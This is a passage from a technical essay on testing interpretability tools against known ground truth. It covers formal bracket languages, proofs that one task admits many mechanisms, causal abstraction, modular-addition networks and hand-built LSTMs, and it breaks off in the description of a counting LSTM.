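# Formal languages and source code as ground truth for validating interpretability tools

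## Why interpretability tools need known answers

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine the calculation, and nobody writes down what those weights compute. Interpretability tools try to recover part of that computation from the activations, the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing an input. For a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, a tool might indicate that one layer encodes the grammatical subject of a sentence, or that a dozen components together carry out some task.

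To check such a finding, a researcher would have to compare it with the right answer, which nobody has for a model trained on natural language. If the finding looks odd, the tool may have failed, or the model may really work in an odd way. One line of research therefore tests tools in settings where researchers fix part of the answer in advance and can check the tool's output against it. This known answer is called ground truth. To obtain it, researchers train networks on strings of brackets, write programs into a network's weights, construct artificial activations, or use source code whose behaviour a computer can record.

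### The missing answer key

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that a good fit to the data may not settle which interpretation is correct. A model translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. One neuron, a single number among the activations, switches on whenever the model picks the masculine article *el*. It may respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's gender, which would not. Every sentence that resembles the training data fits both interpretations. Only sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors can distinguish them, and for ordinary text nobody has a list of the properties that happen to occur together.

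Tools can also return explanations when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained "significant" brain responses from a standard analysis. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for traces of positive or negative sentiment in its activations. Several components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold, and a simple classifier predicted sentiment from the activations with better than trivial accuracy. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random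 network still turns different words into different vectors, so its activations carry information about the words even though it has learned nothing about sentiment.

The random network provides the simplest kind of known answer. A tool should find no mechanism in it, so the test catches false alarms. The test doesn't show whether a tool would find a mechanism that exists or describe it correctly.

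On real models, researchers rely on indirect evidence. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, proposes five criteria for judging explanations: agreement between attribution scores and the effects of interventions, completeness, stability across random seeds and similar choices, causal validity, and usefulness to people. These criteria are sensible, but a wrong explanation can meet several of them. A tool can make the same mistake on every run, and people can find a false explanation helpful. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, warns that evaluations without controls can reward plausible explanations that don't improve predictions of the model's behavior.

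### Transformers and the tools applied to them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the bracket languages below, single brackets. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates the vector at every position layer by layer. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

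- h′ = h + Attention(h)
- h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. Roughly, heads move information between tokens, and MLPs transform it in place. Layers also rescale their inputs, which the two formulas omit. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into a score for every possible next token. Because each component only adds to the stream, its content at any layer is the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added, and researchers can ask what each one contributed.

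Probes and attribution methods are the oldest family of tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy means that the information is present, but the network may never use it. A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on random labels and report the difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity. An attribution method scores how much each input token contributed to an output.

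Circuit discovery is an automatic search for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. The search relies mostly on ablation, in which the researcher replaces an activation with zero, its mean, or its value on another input (resampling) and checks whether the output changes. Ablation can mislead when a network has a second route to the same result, because removing either route alone may change nothing. A circuit has high faithfulness if it alone reproduces the full model's outputs well. A sharper test is the interchange intervention, in which the model runs on one input while some of its activations are set to the values they had on a different input. If those activations represent the number of open brackets, for example, the output should change as though that number had changed.

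Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for feature discovery, is meant to separate these directions. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. In its common form it computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds x from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many latents at once. Researchers then name each latent based on the inputs that activate it. Neither part of the training objective measures how the original network uses the activations, so a latent can have a convincing name and no role in that network's calculation.

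### Bracket languages and probabilistic grammars

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. Theorists use formal languages to work out what transformers can and cannot compute, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work. These languages are also useful for testing interpretability tools, because a short program can label every token of every string with its correct grammatical status.

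Regular languages, the simplest class, need only a deterministic finite automaton to recognize them. This machine has a fixed number of states, changes state as it reads symbols, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Context-free languages allow unlimited nesting. A context-free grammar consists of rules that each replace a single symbol, regardless of the symbols around it.

Dyck languages, the strings of correctly nested brackets, are the standard example of nesting. With two bracket types, `([])` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not. Dyck-k has k bracket types, and Dyck-(k, m) also limits the nesting depth to m. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, define depth as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. They note that the limit loses little realism, since recursion in natural language rarely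 goes deeper than a small constant. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be produced by intersecting a Dyck language with a regular one and then replacing each symbol with a fixed string.

The usual way to process brackets is with a stack, a pile on which one can add or remove only the top item. An opening bracket goes onto the pile; a closing bracket must match the top item and removes it. For the string `( [ ] ) (` the steps are these, with the top of the stack on the right:

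| Token | Depth afterwards | Stack afterwards | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `( [` | `(` `[` `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `)` | 0 | empty | `(` `[` |
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |

The string ends at depth 1, so it needs one more `)` to be a complete Dyck string. Under a depth limit of 2, neither opening bracket would be allowed after the second token. The stack and the allowed continuations are the same after the first, third and fifth tokens, although the text up to each point differs. A tool that recovers the grammar's state should treat those three positions alike.

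To produce training data, researchers usually attach probabilities to the rules. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities that generates strings together with their parse trees, the records of which rule produced which part. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, generated strings with one bracket type from three rules:

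- S → ( S ) with probability 1/2
- S → S S with probability 1/4
- S → nothing with probability 1/4

Starting from S, one possible tree for the string `(())()` is:

```
S
├── S
│   ├── (
│   ├── S
│   │   ├── (
│   │   ├── S → nothing
│   │   └── )
│   └── )
└── S
    ├── (
    ├── S → nothing
    └── )
```

This tree uses the second rule once, the first rule three times and the third rule twice, so its probability is 1/4 × (1/2)³ × (1/4)² = 1/512. Other trees yield the same string, because S can always split in two and one half can produce the empty string. All these trees match the brackets the same way, but a researcher who wants the tree itself as the label has to keep the one the generator used.

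Even the strings do not fully determine the task. Suzgun and colleagues also trained networks on Shuffle-2, which interleaves two independent bracket languages and so permits `([)]`. The string `([])` belongs to both Dyck-2 and Shuffle-2, but after `([`, Dyck-2 allows only `]` as a closing bracket, while Shuffle-2 allows either `]` or `)`.

### Three kinds of ground truth

Knowing the grammar is valuable, but it only tells us about the input. Studies in this field differ in what they fix in advance, which determines what a failed test can prove.

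With ground truth about the data, the researcher knows the grammar, program or hidden state that generated the input, but not how the network handles it. A typical case is a network trained in the ordinary way on Dyck strings. If a probe for nesting depth fails on it, the probe may be too weak, or the network may handle the strings without storing depth. *Pando* is similar in that a known decision tree determines how the model should answer, but not how it computes the answer.

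Researchers have ground truth about a network's mechanism when they know the computation inside it, because they set the weights by hand, compiled a program into them, or trained the network to follow a specified sequence of steps. If a circuit-discovery method returns the wrong components of such a network, researchers can tell that its answer is wrong.

Ground truth about features consists of the directions that make up the activations and the inputs on which each direction is active. Researchers usually get it by constructing the activations themselves as sums of directions they have chosen, which doesn't require a network. An SAE trained on these activations should recover the chosen directions, so researchers can count its errors.

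Knowing that a string has nesting depth 3 does not show that a network represents the number 3, and knowing that it represents the number does not show which direction encodes it. A network that learned freely resembles the models people care about, but nobody can be sure that it learned the expected algorithm. Researchers can remove this doubt by building a network to follow a known algorithm or forcing it to follow one, but a tool that works on such a network may not work on networks that learned on their own.

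### A counter or a stack

Different mechanisms can accept the same strings, which is easiest to see with a single bracket type. Dyck-1, the language of balanced strings of one bracket type, is context-free, and the textbook machine for it has a stack. But *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) points out that a single counter is enough. The counter starts at zero, adds one for `(`, and subtracts one for `)`. The machine rejects the string if the count ever goes below zero and accepts it if the count ends at zero. On `(()`, the counter goes 1, 2, 1, while the stack holds one bracket, then two, then one. Because all the brackets on the stack are alike, the stack stores only their number, as the counter does, so the two machines accept the same strings.

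If the bracket depth never exceeds m, a finite automaton with one state for each depth from 0 to m, plus one for rejection, also works. A transformer could instead use an attention head that gives equal weight to all tokens so far and averages +1 for each `(` and −1 for each `)`. The result is the depth divided by the number of tokens, which is 1/3 after `(()`. To predict whether a closing bracket may come next, the network only has to check whether this average is above zero. It doesn't need the depth itself, although a probe with access to the average and the position could calculate it.

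*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) is an example of this ambiguity. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1 and on shuffles of two, four and six bracket languages, then probed the activations for "stack depth" at each token. Even linear probes were highly accurate, while probes trained on random labels stayed near chance. The researchers describe this result both as stack-like structure and as evidence of counter variables. Stack depth and counter value are the same number, so the probe's accuracy cannot distinguish between them. The random-label control tests for memorisation, so it does not resolve the ambiguity either. The researchers make no causal claim and leave to later work whether the networks use the depth.

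*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the missing property identifiability, which means that the evidence a method uses singles out one explanation. More bracket strings would give a more precise estimate of the probe's accuracy but would not help decide whether the network uses a counter or a stack. That requires a different kind of evidence, such as the results of intervening on the activations or of studying a very small network, where few alternative explanations are possible.

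Suzgun and colleagues came close to the latter. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a state forward. An LSTM with a single hidden unit learned Dyck-1, and a plot of its internal state rises at every `(` and falls at every `)`. This is a very direct view of a counter, though it comes from inspecting a plot rather than intervening on the network.

Adding a second bracket type distinguishes a stack from a counter. After `([` and after `[(` the counts are the same, one open bracket of each type, but the next closing bracket must be `]` in one case and `)` in the other. A stack keeps the order of the open brackets, which the counts lose. On Dyck-2, the best run of Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs accepted only 48.24% of test strings of the lengths seen in training and 1.46% of longer ones. Yet when the task was only to supply the final closing bracket of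 a Dyck-2 string, an LSTM with four hidden units reached perfect accuracy. Its internal states suggested some complicated form of counting, so it would probably have been wrong to infer a stack from that score. The ambiguity is greater for transformers, since Wen and colleagues prove that many different attention patterns solve the bounded Dyck task.

### Earlier tests against known systems

Researchers tested analysis methods on systems with known designs before the transformer was invented. In the 1990s, they trained recurrent networks on regular languages and tried to extract a finite automaton that behaved like each network. Barez and colleagues count this work among the precursors of circuit discovery. A common benchmark is the seven Tomita languages over the letters a and b, which *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) lists. One contains the strings with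 an even number of a's and an even number of b's, and a four-state automaton recognises it. Early methods divided the network's range of internal states into cells, treated each cell as a state of the automaton, and recorded how the network moved between cells. The resulting automaton depended on how finely the researcher divided the range.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) replaced the fixed cells with a learning algorithm that queries the network. The algorithm checks how the network classifies particular strings and proposes an automaton, which the method compares with a second, coarser automaton built from the network's internal states. Where the two automata disagree on a string, the method runs the network on that string to find out which is wrong, and corrects it. Some of their networks had classified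 every training and test string correctly, but the extraction still found strings they misclassified, so they had not learned the intended language.

If an automaton extracted from a network disagrees with the grammar about a string, researchers can run the network on that string to find out whether the extraction tool is wrong or the network departs from the grammar. This works because the claim is only about which strings the network accepts. A claim about how the network decides can't be checked so quickly. Even when the extracted automaton agrees with the grammar, both may still differ from the network on some strings.

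In neuroscience, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* whether the field's standard methods would explain a machine that engineers already understand completely. They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. Then they analysed it as if it were a brain:

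- They disabled transistors one at a time, the counterpart of ablation. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and some transistors mattered for one game only. It would be easy to announce a "Donkey Kong transistor", but the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and have nothing to do with any particular game.
- Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The authors knew that the five they displayed had no direct connection with it.
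- A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator. It also reported a link between two parts of the decoder that in fact work independently.
- A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six signals found ones that matched the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those quantities are real, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes information.

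The same analyses produced true and false findings that looked equally credible, and the authors could tell them apart only because they knew the processor's design. They acknowledge that their experiment has limits. A processor differs from a brain in many ways, the simulation covered only the start-up of the games, and disabling transistors might have been far more informative during a task that isolated one operation. They still see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, which are larger, noisier and harder to manipulate.

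The closest precedent for feature discovery comes from computer vision, where researchers hoped to learn disentangled representations without labels. In such a representation, each number stands for one factor behind an image, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested the idea on seven data sets of images with known factors. They also proved that it cannot work without assumptions about both the data and the method, because any set of two or more independent factors can be all mixed together in infinitely many ways that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. For example, if you rotate the axes of two independent bell-curve variables with equal variance by 45 degrees, the cloud of points looks the same, but each new axis combines both original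 variables.

Despite such a theorem, methods can still succeed in practice if their built-in assumptions suit the data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. Some of the models were good, but nobody could identify them without the true factors. Choosing a setting by its score on one data set and using it on another matched or beat a random choice in only 59.3% of trials, even with the same measure of disentanglement.

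*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) explicitly compares the vision work with work on language models. Sparse autoencoders, like the vision methods, try to recover underlying factors from data without labels, and formal languages can provide known factors to test them against, as the images did for vision. A researcher who has trained a hundred autoencoders on a natural-language model has the same problem as someone with the 12,000 vision models and no labels. Some of the autoencoders may be good, but the activations alone may not show which.

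## Proofs that one task admits many mechanisms

Locatello and colleagues proved that different sets of underlying factors can fit the same images equally well. Mechanisms raise the same difficulty. For bounded Dyck languages, Wen and colleagues worked out exactly which attention patterns allow a simple kind of transformer to solve the task, and many of these patterns look nothing like a stack.

### The stack-like pattern

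A transformer could imitate a stack with an attention head that attends from each closing bracket to the last unmatched opening bracket, which is the top of the stack. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) contains such a design with hand-chosen weights. The first layer computes the depth with the averaging method described earlier, and the second attends to a bracket of the matching depth.

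*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reported the same pattern in trained networks. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads on Dyck strings of up to 50 tokens, some with a special starting symbol and some without. They called a network compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket they checked, at least one head gave its largest weight to the last unmatched opening bracket. Networks with the starting symbol were fully compatible at the lengths seen in training. On Dyck-2, these networks handled 93.34% of strings of 76 to 100 tokens without error, and 58.82% of strings of 102 to 126 tokens.

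Without the starting symbol, compatibility on Dyck-2 was almost zero even for strings of 40 to 50 tokens, on which accuracy was close to perfect. Those networks failed on longer strings. However, the result of Wen and colleagues includes networks that are correct at every length without attending like a stack, so a lack of stack-like attention does not always indicate a shortcut that will eventually fail.

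### The balance condition

Their theorem covers two-layer transformers with what they call a minimal first layer. For each bracket, this layer outputs a vector that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. A closing bracket takes the depth that remains after it, so an opening bracket at depth 3 matches a closing bracket at depth 2. Write e(x) for the vector of bracket x. In the second layer, two learned matrices W_K and W_Q determine how strongly a bracket y attends to a bracket x at or before its position:

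- score(x, y) = e(x)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q e(y)

Each x then contributes exp(score(x, y)) · V e(x) to the output at y, where the matrix V determines what information x sends. Attention divides the sum by the total weight, but this network immediately rescales the result to length one, so only its direction matters. An MLP predicts the next token from this direction and y's own vector.

The balance condition applies to every matching pair, consisting of an opening bracket o and a closing bracket c, and to any two closing brackets y₁ and y₂ that leave at least one bracket open:

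- (e(o) − e(c))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(y₁) − e(y₂)) = 0

Multiplying this out shows that score(o, y) − score(c, y) is the same for every such y. A head may attend strongly or weakly to a matched pair, and may give either member more weight, as long as the ratio between the two weights stays fixed.

To see why the condition is necessary, take an unfinished string that ends in a closing bracket y, and insert the same matched pair into it β times. The stack at the end is unchanged, so the prediction must not change either. The argument resembles the pumping lemma for regular languages, under which one can repeat some stretch of any sufficiently long string without leaving the language. Because the first layer ignores position, the insertions don't alter the vectors of the other brackets. The attention output before rescaling is therefore

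- v + β · [exp(score(o, y)) V e(o) + exp(score(c, y)) V e(c)]

where v comes from the original string. Suppose that the part in square brackets isn't zero. As β grows, it swamps v, and the rescaled output comes to depend only on the inserted pair. But v holds the only record of which opening bracket is still unmatched. Two strings that need different closing brackets would end up with the same prediction, so the part in square brackets has to be zero. The two contributions must then be equal in length and opposite in direction, which gives

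- score(o, y) − score(c, y) = ln(‖V e(c)‖ / ‖V e(o)‖)

The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so the difference is the same for every closing bracket, as the balance condition demands. (The proof assumes that every bracket sends a nonzero vector.)

If the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, the condition is also sufficient for some choice of V and the MLP to make the network predict perfectly. In this construction, each matched pair gets two vectors that point in opposite directions. If the head gives the opening bracket twice the weight of its partner, the partner's vector is twice as long. Every completed pair then cancels, and only the unmatched opening brackets remain.

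The simplest case is uniform attention, in which every token gets the same weight. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be perpendicular vectors of length one for round brackets opened at depths 1, 2 and 3, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ the same for square brackets. For the string `([()`, the last bracket attends equally to five tokens:

| Token | Depth | Vector it sends |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 |
| `(` | 1 | R₁ |
| `[` | 2 | S₂ |
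| `(` | 3 | R₃ |
| `)` | 2 | −R₃ |

The average is (R₁ + S₂)/5. Inserting another pair to make `([[]()` adds S₃ − S₃, so the average becomes (R₁ + S₂)/7. Rescaling turns both into (R₁ + S₂)/√2. The last bracket's vector supplies the current depth, 2, and the MLP reads off the bracket still open at that depth, which is square, so `]` may come next. This head gives the `[` a fifth of its weight and still yields the right answer, whereas a stack-like head would give it nearly all.

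Uniform attention meets the balance condition because setting W_K and W_Q to zero makes every score zero. The first layer can also use uniform attention, since averaging is enough to find the depth. So a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate bounded-depth Dyck strings of any length. When Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed in this way, accuracy exceeded 99%. A heat map of such a network's attention would show no pattern, although the network processes the brackets correctly.

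This result depends partly on the architecture. The construction rescales the attention output before adding the last bracket's own vector, while standard GPT models add first and rescale afterwards. The leftover (R₁ + S₂)/n shrinks as the string grows, so in standard GPT models it eventually becomes negligible next to the last bracket's vector, and the balance condition no longer guarantees a perfect solution at all lengths. A similar condition is still necessary.

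A second theorem covers networks that are only nearly perfect. Let S be the length of what remains when the two contributions of a matched pair fail to cancel completely, and let P be the length of the attention output on a certain short string. For strings of length N,

- S ≤ (C / N) · P

where C doesn't depend on N. Longer strings have room for more pairs, so each pair may leave less behind. The theorem assumes that the loss is smaller than (q(1 − q)/k²)ᴺ times a small constant, where k is the number of bracket types and q the probability of an opening bracket. This excludes networks that fail only on very rare strings, but it is a severe requirement. With two bracket types, q = 1/2 and a maximum depth of 4, as in the paper's experiments, the factor is below 10⁻³⁹ for every length that the theorem covers. No ordinary training run gets close to that, so whether balance matters in practice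 is a question for experiments.

### Attention in trained networks

To test whether training favours stack-like solutions even if others exist, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on Dyck-(2, 4) strings shorter than 28 tokens. All the transformers chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that accurate networks do "not typically" show stack-like attention, but they don't report what proportion did.

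They instead measured how much the patterns varied, using the sum of squared differences between two networks' attention weights on the same string. Over 40 random initialisations, the average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for pairs of random patterns. When they fixed a minimal first layer with a separate coordinate for each combination of bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. The theorem covers this setting, so training evidently reaches only a small part of the range of solutions it allows. However, changing the learning rate or the first-layer vectors led to different patterns, most of which were not stack-like.

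These results conflict less with those of Ebrahimi and colleagues than they seem to. A network with four heads passes the compatibility test if any one head points to the correct bracket, whatever the other three do. The networks of Wen and colleagues had only one head, which had to carry all the information. Neither study counts stack-like networks across many seeds using a shared definition, so it is still unclear how common they are.

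Balance seems related to how well networks handle longer strings, though not in every test. Wen and colleagues tested networks on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length. Networks that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate. They then added a training penalty that applied whenever putting nested, completed pairs in front of a string changed the network's output. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. When they repeated the experiment with unfinished strings, the correlation disappeared, although the penalty still helped. I would trust the balance measure more as a training aid than as a predictor of which networks will generalise.

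A tidy attention pattern can also be misleading. The same researchers trained transformers to copy Dyck strings, and some heads attended mainly to closing brackets. Copying requires no bracket matching, although the pattern could easily be mistaken for it. The network may not need attention at all, because the residual stream can carry each token straight to the output.

### Inspecting one weight matrix

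Researchers who distrust attention patterns might look at the weights directly, but the third theorem of Wen and colleagues limits what they can learn from a single matrix. If a random transformer is wider than a given small one and has four times as many layers, then with high probability it can be made to approximate the small one just by setting some of its weights to zero. Two of the large network's layers imitate each layer of the small one, and the rest pass their input along nearly unchanged.

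Those idle layers can sit anywhere in the stack, so for any matrix in the large network, one can prune the network in two ways that leave that matrix identical but produce different functions. Nobody could tell the two pruned networks apart by studying that matrix alone. The theorem is about which networks exist, and nobody trains networks by pruning random ones like this. It rules out a general guarantee that single matrices are informative, but it doesn't show that they are usually uninformative.

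### Counting the explanations of a small network

The obvious remedy is to study the whole network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did so with networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched in two directions:

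- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit that computes XOR perfectly by itself, then every way of reading its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each.
- Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could play the role of the formulas' intermediate steps. They required every interchange intervention on these neurons to have the effect that the formula predicts. They found 159 such assignments, and both formulas had some.

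An example from their appendix shows where the alternatives come from. One neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. Two readings of this neuron fit every input, depending on where the cut-off is placed. If it is between the lower two levels, the neuron computes "not both". If it is between the upper two, the neuron already computes XOR, and the next layer only has to pass the answer on.

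Other alternatives differ only trivially. In the same example, the neuron's gate can be read as "P or Q" or as "P", where P and Q are the outputs of two earlier neurons. The two gates differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which never happens in this network. In another list, two of the formulas are equivalent by De Morgan's law and use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The researchers try to exclude trivial relabellings, but a stricter count would still be lower. It would remain above one because the choice of cut-off changes where in the network the answer first appears.

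As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. The counts from the first search are lower bounds, because it skipped the densest circuits. Networks trained to a lower loss still had multiple explanations. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

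That last result makes it hard to extrapolate. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so a circuit can count as perfect by getting very few cases right. A language model's inputs are far more varied, which should rule out many candidate circuits, but the model also has vastly more components that could form new ones. Méloux and colleagues took a step in this direction with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its small final section alone had 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit for the first part of the network could continue through each of them.

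### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

In an approach called causal abstraction, researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a proposed algorithm describes a network. The quantity they want to change may not be stored in a single neuron, so they first learn a map that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count the algorithm as a description of the network.

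*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations capable of producing each output. The others are that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose activations that produce the desired output, so the network contributes little beyond keeping its inputs distinct.

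The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Pythia language models read sentences that introduced two people, one of whom then gave something to the other, and had to name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear map, the proposed algorithm matched models with random weights on 100% of interventions. On this evidence, an untrained network would implement the algorithm as well as a trained one. Interchange interventions thus give a false positive on a random network, as the probe did in the dead-salmon test.

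The choice of map can also change where a variable appears to be. In a small network that compares pairs of numbers for equality, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With a nonlinear map, the difference between layers disappeared. A researcher who tried only linear maps might infer that the network uses the intermediate result early and then discards it.

Linear maps distinguished trained from untrained language models much better. Their accuracy rose roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

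### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have also found different mechanisms for the same task in networks they examined in detail. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. They used the circle to compute the sum in at least two ways.

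The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. Its score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct sum. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. Its score is

- |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w.

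A probe for circular representations would succeed on both kinds of network, so it couldn't distinguish them, but the extra factor could. In a network with attention held constant, the score of the correct answer depended on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. After Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles, that formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a clock network. Varying the strength of attention and the width of the network produced sharp transitions between the two mechanisms, and some networks learned neither.

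*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that clock and pizza networks use fundamentally different solutions. In one pizza network, the researchers found a neuron with frequency 15, which responds at intervals of about four numbers (59/15 ≈ 3.9). Groups of neurons with other frequencies correspond to differently spaced sets of answers, and adding the groups' outputs singles out one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. Clock networks do the same. Both descriptions can be right because they apply at different levels of detail. Predicting which additions are difficult for a network still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza.

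### The reach of the proofs and the replies to them

Wen and colleagues state that their results do not contradict work on circuits. They criticize "myopic" interpretation, which examines an attention pattern or a weight matrix in isolation. The balance condition takes a broader view by combining the first layer's output with the attention matrices, and one can see the cancellation by also looking at the vectors that the brackets send. Anyone who studied all these parts of the uniform-attention network together could work out how it solves the task. The results of Méloux and colleagues are more troubling for circuit analysis, because they found many circuits that fit, even though each one runs from input to output.

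One response is to restrict the explanations that a method may consider. Allowing only linear maps blocks Sutter and colleagues' construction, but it also hides any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and there is evidence that networks store some variables this way. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. Another restriction is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

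Testing on inputs of a new kind also helps guard against overly powerful maps. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on the sentences about giving worked on new sentences but failed when the test used names absent from training. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have passed. The same concern arises with simplified models of Dyck networks. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out as well as those it includes.

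A practitioner can also accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe a system with different quantities but make the same predictions. If two circuits predict a model's behaviour equally well and are equally useful for changing it, a practitioner may not care which is "the" mechanism. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on the inputs that matter. A safety argument often concerns untested inputs, where explanations that agree on the tested ones could diverge.

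None of these replies gives a way to tell which explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues listed 45,702 explanations for the XOR network but could not identify one as correct, because training had produced the weights. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the weights themselves or by imposing a mechanism through interchange interventions during training. Even then, a tool might find a second circuit that works just as well as the intended one, and a benchmark that accepts only the intended circuit would count this as an error.

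## Networks with hand-set or compiled weights

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set every weight of four LSTMs by hand and ran five attribution methods on them. The networks solve their tasks perfectly, but only two of the methods produced the scores Hao expected, and only on the simplest task.

### Four hand-built LSTMs

The networks cover three tasks:

- Counting: does a string of a's and b's contain more a's than b's?
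- Subsequences: does a string over a, b, c and d contain `ab`, `bc`, `cd` or `dc`, possibly with other letters in between?
- Brackets: which closing bracket must come next in an unfinished Dyck-2 string?

The counting network has one hidden unit, whose memory c changes with each letter:

- c_new = f · c_old + i · g

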